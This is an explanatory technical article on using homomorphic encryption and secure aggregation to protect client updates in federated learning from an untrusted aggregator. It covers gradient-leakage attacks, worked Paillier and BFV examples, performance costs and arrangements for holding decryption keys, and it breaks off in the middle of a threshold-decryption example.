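# Homomorphic encryption in federated learning with an untrusted aggregator, and how its computation can be verified

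## Why encrypt what clients send to an aggregator?

Federated learning trains or tests a machine learning model on data that several parties hold and do not want to pool. Each party, called a client, computes a result from its own records and sends it to a server, the aggregator, which combines the results of all clients. Clients, such as phones, banks or hospitals, never send their raw data, but the results they send can reveal that data.

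Homomorphic encryption is one remedy. It lets a computer calculate with numbers it cannot read, so an aggregator can add up encrypted results and return an encrypted total. Clients no longer have to trust the aggregator with their results, but they still have to trust it to add them correctly, unless something else in the system lets them check the total.

### One round of federated learning

Each round begins with all clients holding the same model, whose parameters $w$ are a long list of numbers. Client $i$ trains the model on its own data by computing a gradient $g_i$, which measures how the model's error changes with each parameter, and moving the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the error: $w_i = w - \eta g_i$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The client sends $w_i$ to the aggregator, which averages the parameters from all clients and sends the average back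 as the starting point of the next round. Training stops when the model no longer improves much.

Designs differ in what exactly travels. Under the rule known as FedSGD, a client sends the gradient from a single batch of examples. Under FedAvg it takes several steps locally and sends the net result. It may send the whole new model or only the change since the last one, which can be cheaper to transmit, as Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of verifiable federated learning, point out. ("SoK" is short for "systematization of knowledge", a label that security researchers put on surveys.) Either way, the usual aggregation rule is linear:

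$$w^* = \lambda_1 w_1 + \lambda_2 w_2 + \dots + \lambda_L w_L$$

Here $L$ is the number of clients and the weights $\lambda_i$ are public. Setting every weight to $1/L$ gives the plain average. If the aggregator only adds and scales, the encryption scheme needs to support only those operations, and such schemes usually have less overhead than those that support arbitrary computation.

Clients can also send results instead of model updates. Hospitals testing a finished model might each send a small table of counts, such as tumours found, tumours missed and false alarms, which the aggregator adds cell by cell. Or each client might run its own model on the same case and send a vector of scores, one per possible diagnosis, for the aggregator to combine. One wrong entry in a model update with millions of entries may make no difference to the trained model, but one wrong cell in a four-cell count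 table changes the published error rate.

Federated learning deployments are either cross-silo or cross-device. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are organisations that stay online from round to round. There are typically between 2 and 100 of them, according to *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022). In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or other small devices, possibly billions of them, on slow connections. Any of them may drop out at any time, and a given phone may take part in only one round.

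### How results leak the data behind them

If a hospital reports one case of a rare disease, the aggregator learns about one patient directly from the count. Gradients leak information too, but extracting it takes some algebra.

Suppose the first layer of a neural network connects every input to every neuron, and each neuron fires only when the weighted sum of its inputs, plus a constant called the bias, is positive. If just one example $x$ in the client's batch makes a certain neuron fire, then the gradient for that neuron's weights is $c \cdot x$ and the gradient for its bias is $c$, for some number $c$. The aggregator does not know $c$, but it can recover the training example $x$ exactly by dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient.

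Most neurons fire on several examples at once, and there the division yields only a useless mixture. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, found a way past this. Once the server has recovered one example, it can compute what that example contributed to the gradient and subtract it. Some neurons that had fired on two examples now have only one left, so the division works on them too, and so on in a cascade. (The subtraction requires the example's label. The server tries every label and keeps the one that reproduces the observed bias gradient, a test that also weeds out the mixtures.)

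In their experiments, a server that followed the protocol and only looked at the gradients recovered 99.7% of the images in ImageNet batches of 64, 94.7% in batches of 128 and 17.5% in batches of 256. The results varied a good deal with the data. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the same attack recovered about half of a batch of 64 and under 2% of a batch of 128. A server that also tampered with the model's biases before sending the model to clients recovered more than 90% at batch sizes of several hundred on many of the datasets.

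These numbers come from a single FedSGD step on a small network with random starting weights and a fully connected first layer. The attack does not yet extend to networks that begin with a convolutional layer, as most image models do, or to clients that take several steps, as most deployments allow. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, studied a different family of attacks, in which the server starts from a guessed image and adjusts it until the gradient it would produce matches the client's. They judged reconstruction improbable against modern image classifiers and object detectors, even when the batch held one image. Most of the team work at Scaleout Systems, a company that sells federated learning software, but they limit their conclusion to vision models and exclude servers that tamper with the model and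 attackers who have a generative model trained on similar data.

The two findings are compatible, since they concern different attacks on different networks. Together they suggest that the risk depends on details of architecture and training that a hospital's lawyers cannot assess. Valadi and colleagues describe a pilot in which two Swedish healthcare providers tried to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection concluded that the model weights they exchanged might contain sensitive information open to such attacks, and the project was not extended. In 2025, the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor similarly advised, in AEPD's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, against assuming that the exchanged data, or even the finished models, are anonymous. If the aggregator never sees an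 individual client's output, nobody has to determine how much that output would have revealed.

### What homomorphic encryption hides and what it allows

Public-key encryption works with a pair of keys. Anyone who has the public key can turn a message into a ciphertext, a string that looks random, and only the holder of the secret key can turn it back. A homomorphic scheme has one more operation, which takes two ciphertexts and produces a third. For an additively homomorphic scheme,

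$$\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Add}(\mathrm{Enc}(v), \mathrm{Enc}(w))) = v + w$$

and nobody needs the secret key to carry out the addition.

Encryption changes a federated round very little. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa, 2026) describes the simplest version. The clients generate the keys together before training. In each round they train locally, encrypt their updates with the public key and send them to the aggregator, which computes the average on the ciphertexts. The clients receive the encrypted average and decrypt it themselves.

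Cryptographers define the secrecy of such a scheme by a game. An adversary with the public key, who can therefore encrypt any message, picks two messages of the same length. A referee encrypts one of them at random and gives the adversary the ciphertext. The scheme has indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack, or IND-CPA, if no efficient adversary can tell which message was encrypted noticeably more often than by guessing. Encryption must use fresh randomness every time, because otherwise the adversary could encrypt both messages itself and compare the results with the ciphertext. In federated learning, IND-CPA means that an aggregator with only the ciphertexts and the public key learns nothing about the updates except their length.

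The adversary in the game never sees a decrypted result, so the guarantee doesn't apply to an aggregator that does, or to anyone who obtains the secret key. The game also doesn't cover alteration of ciphertexts. Suppose a client encrypts the count 12. The aggregator cannot tell that it is 12, but it can encrypt 5 under the same public key and add the two ciphertexts to get a valid encryption of 17. Decrypting it gives 17, with no sign that the count was changed.

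Ordinary secure messaging uses authenticated encryption, which adds a second guarantee to IND-CPA: without the key, nobody can create a new valid ciphertext. No homomorphic scheme can offer this guarantee, because the aggregator's job is to create new valid ciphertexts from old ones. The same ability lets it tamper with them, so evidence that it did the right computation has to come from something other than the encryption.

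### Adversaries and goals

How much this matters depends on how the aggregator is expected to behave. A semi-honest (or "honest-but-curious") aggregator follows the protocol but tries to learn whatever it can from the messages it receives. A malicious aggregator may do anything, including sending different messages to different clients or returning a made-up result. Either kind may also collude with some of the clients by pooling what they know.

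The simple scheme above, in which all clients share one secret key, fails if the aggregator colludes with even one client. The aggregator holds every client's ciphertexts, and any client could give it the key to decrypt them. Five hospitals that know each other and have signed contracts may reasonably accept that risk. The scheme makes no sense for a million phones, because the aggregator could enrol a phone of its own and get the key that way.

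Two goals recur throughout the literature, and *SoK*, a survey of cryptographic aggregation by Mansouri, Önen and colleagues (2023), defines both. The first is *aggregator obliviousness*, which Shi and colleagues devised for sensor networks. It requires that a semi-honest aggregator learn nothing beyond what it could work out from the sum of the clients' inputs. If some clients collude with it, it may also learn the sum of the remaining clients' inputs, but nothing more. For example, if eight of ten clients collude, the aggregator can subtract their values and learn the total for the other two, but not either one's input. If nine collude, it can learn the tenth client's input, which the definition allows.

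*Aggregate integrity* means that clients can detect any result from a malicious aggregator that differs from the sum of their inputs. The definition also requires that malicious clients cannot shift the result far as long as enough others are honest. This is a separate problem, because the aggregator can correctly add up the inputs even if a client has doubled its real values. Against a malicious aggregator, the definition requires only detection, so an aggregator can stop the training without violating it, either by refusing to answer or by returning results that the clients keep rejecting.

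A system can provide secrecy or integrity without the other. If clients published signed updates, anyone could redo the sum, so there would be integrity but no secrecy. Plain homomorphic aggregation keeps the updates secret but doesn't ensure that the sum is correct. Security proofs often cover only one of these goals. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) proves that its protocol keeps honest users' inputs private even when other participants break the rules, but leaves aside correctness in that setting as much harder.

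Testing the returned model would let clients catch a crude forgery, but it would not show that the model came from the declared computation. Rizzini and colleagues make this distinction, and they point to a theoretical result that an untrusted trainer can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for chosen outputs, that no efficient test can find. Counts have no quality to test, so a forged total of 1,340 looks as good as a true one of 1,430.

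### Should the aggregator see the sum?

Aggregator obliviousness allows the aggregator to learn the total, and most protocols reveal it to the aggregator. Mansouri and colleagues treat the aggregated model as public because every client receives it anyway. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues disagree, arguing that the field inherited this assumption from sensor networks, where the aggregator needed the total and the sensors never received it. In federated learning, the clients need the result every round, and the aggregator only has to coordinate. Since the sum can leak information, Morona-Mínguez and colleagues see no reason to reveal it to an aggregator that does not need it, although they would let the aggregator have, for example, the final model.

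The reasons to let the aggregator see the sum are mostly practical. Bonawitz and colleagues, who had Google's phone users in mind, expected their server to spot obviously malformed results and rerun the round with other clients, which requires seeing the results. And if phones come and go, something has to keep the model between rounds and give it to newcomers, who would all need the decryption key if the model were encrypted. So it seems best to hide the sum from the aggregator when a few stable institutions can keep the keys, and to accept that it will see the sum when the clients are phones. But when the sum is hidden, only the clients can notice that a result is absurd.

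### Masking, the main alternative

Pairwise masking is an alternative to encryption for adding numbers without revealing them. Every two clients agree on a random number, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts. Say three clients hold 5, 7 and 9. The first and second agree on 40, the first and third on 13, and the second and third on 28. They send 5 + 40 + 13 = 58, 7 − 40 + 28 = −5 and 9 − 13 − 28 = −32. The three messages add up to 21, the correct total, because the masks cancel. Real protocols work modulo a fixed number, so that each message looks uniformly random. If the third client disappears before sending, the server gets 53 instead of 12, because the masks 13 and 28 no longer cancel. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each client split the key behind its masks among the others, so that a set number of remaining clients can rebuild it. Each client also adds a second,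 private mask, which keeps its value hidden if its message arrives after the others have rebuilt its key.

The communication overhead is modest. With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit values each, a client sends and receives 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. Dropouts greatly increase the server's computing time. With 1,000 clients and vectors of 100,000 entries, the prototype server needed about 5 seconds when everyone stayed and nearly 7 minutes when 30% dropped out. A later variant, SecAgg+, has each client share masks with only some of the others, as *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) recounts. The open-source framework Flower offers both protocols.

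Like homomorphic encryption, masking does not stop the server from changing the total. The server removes the last masks and can add anything to the sum before announcing it. Several verification schemes therefore start from masked sums. *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (2025) combines masking with homomorphic authenticators, which are keyed tags on each client's data that anyone can merge into a valid tag on the sum.

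## How can a server add numbers it cannot read?

In 1999, Pascal Paillier published an encryption scheme in which multiplying two ciphertexts adds the numbers inside them. With small numbers, anyone can check this property on a pocket calculator. Federated learning systems still use the scheme, but newer ones based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, handle long vectors far faster.

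### How Paillier's scheme works

The expression $a \bmod b$ means the remainder after dividing $a$ by $b$. A key pair is made from two large primes $p$ and $q$ of the same length. Their product is $n = pq$, and $d = \mathrm{lcm}(p-1, q-1)$ is the smallest positive number that both $p-1$ and $q-1$ divide. The public key is $n$ and a number $g$, and the secret key is $d$. Several choices of $g$ are valid, but $g = n+1$ always works and keeps the arithmetic simple.

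To encrypt a whole number $m$ between 0 and $n-1$, a client picks a random $r$ that shares no factor with $n$ and computes

$$c = g^m \cdot r^n \bmod n^2$$

To decrypt, the holder of $d$ computes

$$m = \frac{\ell(c^d \bmod n^2)}{\ell(g^d \bmod n^2)} \bmod n, \qquad \ell(x) = \frac{x-1}{n}$$

Dividing by a number modulo $n$ means multiplying by its inverse, the number that turns it into 1.

Decryption works because $r^{nd}$ equals 1 modulo $n^2$, so raising $c$ to the power $d$ removes the random factor and leaves $(1+n)^{md}$. This expands to $1 + mdn$ plus terms that contain $n^2$ and so vanish modulo $n^2$. The function $\ell$ subtracts the 1 and divides by $n$ to give $md$, and the division by $d$ then gives $m$. For anyone who does not know $d$, the random factor remains and hides the message.

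Now multiply two ciphertexts:

$$c_1 c_2 = g^{m_1} r_1^n \cdot g^{m_2} r_2^n = g^{m_1 + m_2} (r_1 r_2)^n \bmod n^2$$

The result is an encryption of $m_1 + m_2$ with the random value $r_1 r_2$. Raising a ciphertext to a known power $k$ multiplies the hidden value by $k$, because $c^k = g^{km}(r^k)^n$ is an encryption of $km$. Neither operation needs the secret key. Nobody knows a way to multiply two hidden values, so the scheme is only additively homomorphic.

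### A sum of three scores

If $p = 5$ and $q = 7$, then $n = 35$, $n^2 = 1225$, $d = \mathrm{lcm}(4, 6) = 12$ and $g = 36$. Three clients hold the scores 4, 7 and 9 and pick the random values 2, 3 and 4.

| Score $m$ | Random $r$ | $36^m \bmod 1225$ | $r^{35} \bmod 1225$ | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 141 | 18 | 88 |
| 7 | 3 | 246 | 607 | 1097 |
| 9 | 4 | 316 | 324 | 709 |

For the first client, $141 \times 18 = 2538$, which is 88 modulo 1225. The server receives 88, 1097 and 709, multiplies them modulo 1225 and gets 824.

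A client with the secret key computes $824^{12} \bmod 1225 = 1051$ and $\ell(1051) = 1050/35 = 30$. It also computes $36^{12} \bmod 1225 = 421$ and $\ell(421) = 12$. The inverse of 12 modulo 35 is 3, because $12 \times 3 = 36$. The decrypted sum is therefore $30 \times 3 \bmod 35 = 20$, which matches $4 + 7 + 9$. To triple the first score, the server would compute $88^3 \bmod 1225 = 372$, which decrypts to $3 \times 4 = 12$.

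The random values supply the fresh randomness that IND-CPA requires. Without them, 4 would always encrypt to 141.

### Why real keys are so long

Anyone can factor 35 into 5 and 7 and work out that $d = 12$. Paillier's scheme is secure only if nobody can factor $n$, so $n$ has to be very large. *PriVeriFL* (Wang, Polato and colleagues, 2024) treats 2,048 bits (617 decimal digits) as the minimum secure length. Ciphertexts are remainders modulo $n^2$, so each one takes 4,096 bits even if it encrypts a single digit.

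A long modulus may not be enough to keep Paillier's scheme secure. On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but the companies didn't name the algorithms. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had attended a briefing and told people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. RSA is a widely used scheme that, like Paillier's, fails if someone factors its modulus.

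If the weakness turns out to be a faster way to factor, it would break Paillier's scheme as well as RSA, and an aggregator could decrypt any old ciphertexts it had kept. The two companies see no immediate threat to the public. Still, it seems unwise to build a new system on Paillier if the data, such as medical records, must stay secret for decades.

### Turning updates into whole numbers

Paillier's scheme encrypts whole numbers, while a model update consists of fractions such as −0.01614979. The usual remedy is fixed-point encoding, which multiplies every value by the same large constant, rounds it, and divides by that constant after decryption. Wang and colleagues multiply by $10^8$, which turns the example above into −1,614,979. *Encryption-Compatible Clustered Federated Learning via Distributed Expectation-Maximization over Metadata* (2026) uses $10^9$. The upper half of the range represents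 negative numbers. With $n = 35$, 32 stands for −3, and adding 5 gives 37, which reduces to the correct sum, 2, modulo 35.

Federated averaging usually gives more weight to clients with more data. The server cannot divide encrypted values, since fractions don't exist modulo $n$, but it can weight them by whole numbers. In PriVeriFL, the server raises each client's ciphertext to the power of that client's number of training records and multiplies the results. The clients decrypt the product and divide by the total number of records.

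A sum that is too large overflows without any warning. Suppose the three clients above have weights 1, 2 and 3, so the weighted sum is $4 + 14 + 27 = 45$. The server computes $88 \cdot 1097^2 \cdot 709^3 \bmod 1225 = 93$, which decrypts to 10 because 45 is outside the range and wraps around. A 2,048-bit $n$ has room for any realistic sum, and encrypting one parameter at a time leaves nearly all of that room unused.

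Packing puts that room to use. Say each client has two values, (4, 7), (7, 1) and (9, 5), and writes them in slots of three digits: 004007, 007001 and 009005. One addition gives 020013, which holds both sums, 20 and 13. This works only if each slot can hold the largest possible sum, since a carry would corrupt the neighbouring slot. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient and Multi-Private Key Secure Aggregation Scheme for Federated Learning*, state the exact condition. If $L$ clients each hold values up to $M$, the multiplier of each slot must satisfy

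$$a_i > L M (a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_{i-1}), \qquad a_1 = 1$$

and the largest possible packed sum must stay below the limit of the plaintext. For three clients with values up to 9, the tightest multipliers are 1, 28 and 784. Yang and colleagues call this a super-increasing sequence, and they use it to compress a gradient into a single number before encrypting it.

BatchCrypt, a system Chengliang Zhang and colleagues presented in 2020, made packing popular in federated learning. It writes negative values in two's complement, the format computers use internally, so −7 in ten bits becomes $1024 - 7$, or 1111111001. Adding 9, which is 0000001001, gives 10000000010. The last ten bits equal 2, the correct answer, and the extra 1 goes into padding bits placed between the slots to hold it.

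A single extreme value would force every slot to be wide, so BatchCrypt also clips gradients to a fixed range and rounds them coarsely. Wang and colleagues, who compared their own system with BatchCrypt, report that this reduces accuracy by up to 1%.

PriVeriFL adopts the two's complement layout with two padding bits per slot, which can hold the carries from adding at most four values. But multiplying a packed plaintext by a client's record count is equivalent to adding it that many times. With thousands of records, the carries would overflow into neighboring slots, so a real deployment needs wider slots. For two-digit values and 60,000 training records in total, 24 bits per slot are enough, and 85 values fit into one plaintext. The ciphertext sizes that Wang and colleagues report imply about 113 values per plaintext, or 18 bits each.

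### Lattice schemes: hiding numbers in noise

The two lattice schemes most common in federated learning are BFV, named after Brakerski, Fan and Vercauteren, and CKKS, named after Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. Both hide a message by adding a value that looks random and a small amount of random noise.

A version with single numbers shows the idea. Let the modulus be $Q = 1000$, the secret key $s = 123$ and the scale $\Delta = 40$. To encrypt $m$, a client picks a random $a$ and a small noise value $e$, computes

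$$b = \Delta m + e - a s \bmod Q$$

and sends the pair $(b, a)$. The three scores could become:

| Score $m$ | Random $a$ | Noise $e$ | Ciphertext $(b, a)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 417 | 2 | (871, 417) |
| 7 | 250 | −1 | (529, 250) |
| 9 | 638 | 3 | (889, 638) |

The server adds the pairs and gets (289, 305). The key holder computes $289 + 305 \times 123 \bmod 1000 = 804$, which is $40 \times 20$ plus the combined noise of 4. Dividing by 40 gives 20.1. BFV rounds this to the exact integer 20, while CKKS returns 20.1 and treats the error as part of the approximation.

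The noise provides the security by making every equation wrong by a small, unknown amount. Without it, anyone who knew one client's score could usually solve the equation for $s$. An attacker could still break this toy example by trying all thousand values of $s$. In the real schemes, $m$, $s$, $a$ and $e$ are polynomials with $N$ coefficients, where $N$ is a power of two such as 2,048 or 8,192, and nobody knows an efficient way to find $s$. This problem is called ring learning with errors.

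Lattice schemes suit long vectors because they encode messages as polynomials. Each coefficient of $m$ carries one value, so a single ciphertext holds $N$ values, compared with perhaps a hundred in a packed Paillier ciphertext. Adding two ciphertexts means adding their coefficients, which are only a few dozen bits long, so ordinary processors can do it very quickly.

In the toy, clients encrypt with the secret key. With a public key $(p_0, p_1) = (-s p_1 + e', p_1)$, a client instead picks a small random polynomial $u$ and noise $e_0, e_1$ and sends

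$$(c_0, c_1) = (\Delta m + u p_0 + e_0,\; u p_1 + e_1)$$

Decryption computes $c_0 + c_1 s$. The large terms $-u s p_1$ and $u s p_1$ cancel, leaving $\Delta m + u e' + e_0 + s e_1$, which is the scaled message plus noise.

BFV sets the scale to about $Q/t$, where $t$ is the number of different integer values a sum can take. As *Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) explains, decryption is exact as long as the noise stays below $Q/2t$. A larger $Q$ leaves more room for noise but weakens security unless $N$ also grows.

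Morona-Mínguez and colleagues give worst-case noise bounds that can be used to work out the ciphertext size. If no noise coefficient exceeds 19.2 and $N = 2048$, a fresh public-key ciphertext has noise of at most $(2N + 1) \times 19.2$, or about 79,000. Adding the ciphertexts of 32 clients multiplies this bound by 32. For sums of up to 20 bits, $Q$ then needs about 43 bits. A ciphertext consists of two polynomials, so each value takes 86 bits in transit, roughly 2.7 times as many as a 32-bit number.

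CKKS returns a sum with an error of at most (noise)/$\Delta$. That rarely matters for training. In *A Privacy-Centric Approach* (2025), a model averaged under CKKS had exactly the same test accuracy as one averaged in the clear, 65.92%. The noise can matter when an algorithm depends on finer differences: *Encryption-Compatible Clustered Federated Learning* found that it affected how well the system sorted clients into groups, and recommended more precise parameters. BFV is the natural choice for tables of counts, where an answer is either right or wrong. (CKKS noise also carries information about the secret key, which makes it risky to show decrypted results to the aggregator.)

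The December 2026 disclosures look better for BFV and CKKS than for Paillier. Anthropic and OpenAI reported that the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, and most of the algorithms NIST selected rest on lattices, as BFV and CKKS do. This doesn't guarantee that BFV and CKKS are unaffected, because homomorphic schemes use a much larger modulus relative to the noise than those standards do, and the statement mentions Anthropic's own recent papers on lattice cryptography only to say that they are unrelated.

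### What it costs

Wang and colleagues encrypted a million 32-bit numbers with Paillier on a desktop computer. They first put one value in each ciphertext, then used their own packed scheme, which encrypts only two decimal digits of each value. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues encrypted 16.4 million numbers per client with lattice schemes on a server, with each client using its own key. All times below are for a single processor thread.

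| Method | Numbers | Encryption | Decryption | Encrypted update, bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paillier, one value per ciphertext | 1 million | 8,318 s | 2,373 s | about 4,100 |
| Paillier, packed, two digits (PriVeriFL) | 1 million | 73 s | 21 s | 68 |
| BFV, sums of 21 bits | 16.4 million | 2.56 s | 2.13 s | 42 |
| CKKS, error near $2^{-30}$ | 16.4 million | 2.53 s | 2.34 s | 42 |

Per number, BFV encryption was more than 400 times as fast as packed Paillier and about 50,000 times as fast as plain Paillier. The machines and programming languages differed, so the exact ratios mean little, but the choice of language can't explain differences this large. Encrypting with a public key is slower than encrypting with one's own key, but a public-key BFV variant still took only 6.45 seconds in the same tests. The 42 bits don't include the decryption share that each client must also send,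 which takes up the same amount of space.

With 32 clients, the aggregator needed about 1.4 seconds to compute the sum. At higher precision, with a 92-bit modulus, BFV decryption still took 2.06 seconds, but CKKS decryption took 13.15 seconds because its values no longer fitted into a machine word. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues attribute this gap partly to their software. Based on size, they recommend BFV for exact or low-precision sums and CKKS as the required precision grows.

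These small ciphertexts depend on tuning the parameters. *Encryption-Compatible Clustered Federated Learning* ran CKKS with parameters it calls standard, $N = 16384$ and a chain of primes of 60, 50, 50 and 60 bits. Much of the chain's length supports multiplications, which a plain sum doesn't use. A team that uses a library's usual settings can therefore send several times more data than necessary.

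How much the encryption slows training depends on the model. In *FedBit* (2025), encryption on an ordinary processor took 7.5% of a round on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, and 51.9% on CIFAR-10, a harder image set. Moving the work to dedicated hardware cut the CIFAR-10 share to 4.5% and the round from 21.3 to 9.3 seconds. In the same comparison, BatchCrypt took 1,643 seconds just to encrypt the CIFAR-10 model.

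Hybrid homomorphic encryption reduces the load on clients. Each client encrypts its update with a fast conventional cipher that adds almost nothing to the length, and the server converts the result into a homomorphic ciphertext by running the cipher's decryption under encryption. *Federated Learning* (2025) tested this approach with BFV and a cipher called PASTA. Total traffic was half that of BFV alone, and client encryption time fell from 3.18 to 0.33 seconds. But the conversion took the server 1,451 seconds for one client with 8,000 parameters, and with four clients the server was about 62,000 times slower than with BFV alone. This is far too slow at present for a model with millions of parameters, unless the server can do most of the work in advance.

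### Encrypting only part of the update

A client can reduce the overhead of encryption by encrypting only the sensitive part of its update. FedML-HE (Jin et al., 2023) and several successors encrypt the parameters that would reveal the most about the training data and send the rest unencrypted.

It is difficult to know which parameters those are. *SelectiveShield* (2025) points out that the sensitive parameters differ between clients with different kinds of data, but all clients must encrypt the same positions or the server cannot add the ciphertexts. It encrypts the parameters on a shared list and adds random noise to the rest. *SenseCrypt* (2025) assumes a semi-honest server that attacks only through the unencrypted parameters.

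Even that server may learn a lot. In *GDBR*, Zhang (2024) attacked systems that encrypt only a network's last layer, which produces the classification. The attack recovered the labels of the training examples from the gradients of a single unencrypted layer.

PriVeriFL instead splits every parameter by its digits. Wang and colleagues keep eight decimal places, encrypt the first two with Paillier, and send the other six to the aggregator under a conventional cipher whose key the aggregator has. They confusingly call these decimal digits "bits", and the "high bits" they consider harmless are the third to eighth places, the least significant ones.

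Their evidence comes from an image classifier they trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of pictures. They ran a membership inference attack on it, which tries to tell whether a given picture was in the training set. They then replaced the eighth decimal place of every parameter with zero, then the seventh and eighth, and so on. The attack worked as well as before until they reached the second place, when its accuracy dropped to 50%, the same as guessing. An attack that reconstructs faces from a small face recognition model failed at the same point.

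Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attack results are not proof, so they also measured how much the model's predictions still revealed about the correct labels. On CIFAR-100, this fell only slightly, from 3.867 to 3.861, when they deleted digit places three to eight, but it fell to 0.469 when they also deleted the second. They then ran the model with all 256 combinations of digits kept or deleted and calculated each digit's average contribution. The first two places contributed 0.525 and 0.442, the third 0.028, and the rest almost nothing.

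This shows that the first two digits are enough for an attack. PriVeriFL needs the other six not to be enough, because the aggregator sees them. Wang and colleagues never ran either attack on digits three to eight alone. The test with 256 combinations includes that case, but it measures whether the model still classifies correctly, and an aggregator doesn't need a working classifier to get a patient's data.

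The leak appears serious because the aggregator in PriVeriFL chooses the initial model and so knows every starting value. Suppose one parameter starts at 0.07327445 and a client's training moves it to 0.07311202. The aggregator receives 0.00311202, subtracts the last six digits of the starting value, 0.00327445, and infers a change of −0.00016243. The true change could differ from this by a multiple of 0.01, but single parameters seldom move that far in one round. An aggregator that does this for every parameter recovers the client's update almost completely. It can then average the recovered models to get the starting point of the next round.

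Sending only the change in each parameter would be no better, because most changes are so small that their first two decimal places are zero. Wang and colleagues suggest starting from the third digit when there are leading zeros, but their own illustration includes the parameter 0.00356066, which the aggregator receives in full.

PriVeriFL cut communication for a million parameters from 493 MB with plain Paillier to 8.1 MB, or 1.65%, and cut single-threaded encryption and decryption time to 0.88%. Packing alone accounts for the reduction in computing time. The plain Paillier baseline encrypts one value per ciphertext, and fitting 113 values into each cuts the number of encryptions to 1/113, or 0.88%. Partial encryption reduces computing time only by making the slots narrower, so that more values fit in each ciphertext.

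Encrypting all eight digits would add about 20 bits to each 18-bit slot, so 53 values would fit instead of 113. By that estimate, encryption would take about 155 seconds on one thread instead of 73, and the client would send 9.2 MB instead of 8.1 MB.

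## Who holds the decryption key?

Homomorphic encryption protects client outputs only from people who don't have the secret key, but somebody must have it to decrypt the result. Designers have tried four arrangements for holding the key.

| Arrangement | Who else can read one client's output | Who must collude with the aggregator to expose it | If a client drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clients share one key | Any client that gets the ciphertext | One client | The others can still decrypt |
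| A separate party holds the key | That party, if it gets the ciphertext | The key holder | The others are unaffected |
| Clients hold shares of a key, and any $t$ of them can decrypt | Nobody alone | $t$ clients | Decryption works while $t$ clients remain |
| Each of $L$ clients has its own key | Nobody alone | All $L-1$ other clients, who could work it out from the sum anyway | The round usually fails |

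### One key for everyone

PriVeriFL, the Paillier system discussed above, has two versions. All clients in PriVeriFL-A hold the same key pair, while each client in PriVeriFL-B holds only a share of the secret key.

When clients share a decryption key, the aggregator can expose one client's data by sending a single message to another. In the Paillier example, suppose the aggregator forwards the first client's ciphertext, 88, to the third client, who knows $d = 12$. The third client computes $88^{12} \bmod 1225 = 456$ and $\ell(456) = 13$, then multiplies by 3 to get 39, which is 4 modulo 35, the first client's score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that one colluding client is enough to expose every client's model updates in PriVeriFL-A.

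A curious client that shares the decryption key may not need the aggregator's help, because it can decrypt any traffic it intercepts. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues therefore accept a shared key only if each client has a private channel to the aggregator. Hybrid encryption has the same weakness. Each client sends the key of its conventional cipher in homomorphically encrypted form, so any other client can decrypt that key and then the update.

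*Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning using Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) proposes two fixes. The client either applies a mask to the cipher's key, which the server then removes, or encrypts the already encrypted key again with the server's RSA public key. Both protect against a client that eavesdrops, but neither helps if the server passes on what it obtains by removing the mask or the RSA encryption.

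When all clients share one key, some can drop out without preventing decryption. In PriVeriFL-A, the aggregator waits until a deadline, adds the updates that have arrived, and announces which clients' updates it included. Any client can then decrypt the result alone. But each additional client holds another copy of the key. If thirty hospitals share a key, an intruder who steals it from any one of them and records the traffic to the aggregator can read the updates of all thirty.

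### An outside key holder

In *SenseCrypt*, a separate server generates the keys, holds the secret key, decrypts each aggregate and sends the plaintext model to the clients. The aggregator only adds ciphertexts, and the clients never receive the secret key. Here too, decryption still works when clients drop out. The clients also don't have to decrypt anything, which suits phones.

The drawback is that everyone has to trust the key server. It sees every version of the global model, and together with the aggregator it can read every update, so the two servers need independent operators. A consortium gains very little if one IT provider runs both. Clients also receive only the finished model, so they can't tell whether the aggregator added correctly or the key server decrypted the right ciphertext.

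Sometimes the aggregator has the key. In a demonstration app for the Flower framework, *Federated Learning with Homomorphic Encryption and Flower*, clients encrypt their updates with CKKS, and the server adds the ciphertexts and decrypts the total. The app does not decrypt individual updates, but a server with the key could, so the encryption protects the updates from eavesdroppers but not from the aggregator.

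### Threshold decryption, step by step

In threshold encryption, nobody ever has the whole secret key. Hosseini, Chen and Khisti describe a version based on BFV in *Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption*. The small numbers from the earlier lattice example are enough to illustrate it. The modulus is 1000, the scale is 40, and three clients have the scores 4, 7 and 9.

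The clients first agree on a public random number, $p_1 = 417$. Each client $i$ picks a small secret $s_i$ and some noise $e_i$, and publishes $p_{0,i} = -p_1 s_i + e_i \bmod 1000$.

| Client | Secret $s_i$ | Noise $e_i$ | Published value $p_{0,i}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 750 |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | 833 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 333 |

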